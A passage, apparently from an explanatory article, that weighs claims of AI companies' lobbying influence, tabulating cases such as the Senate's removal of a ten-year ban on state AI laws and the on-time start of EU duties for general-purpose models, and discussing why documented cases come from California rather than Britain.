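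| Ten-year ban on state AI laws | Contradicted | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Requests to delay EU duties for general-purpose models | Contradicted | The duties started on time |
| Super PAC campaign against Alex Bores | Contradicted as influence on policy | He lost, but the winner also wants strict regulation |

Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts* suggests that AI companies can point to Trump's order as evidence of their growing clout. But that claim doesn't show that lobbying caused the order, because a lobbyist seeking clients would make it either way.

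Rishi Sunak's jobs at Anthropic and Microsoft are not in the table because nobody has identified a government decision that they changed. Both documented cases come from California, where letters to legislators and staff analyses of bills are public. Companies may have had just as much influence in Britain, where they could have made similar requests by phone, leaving no public record.
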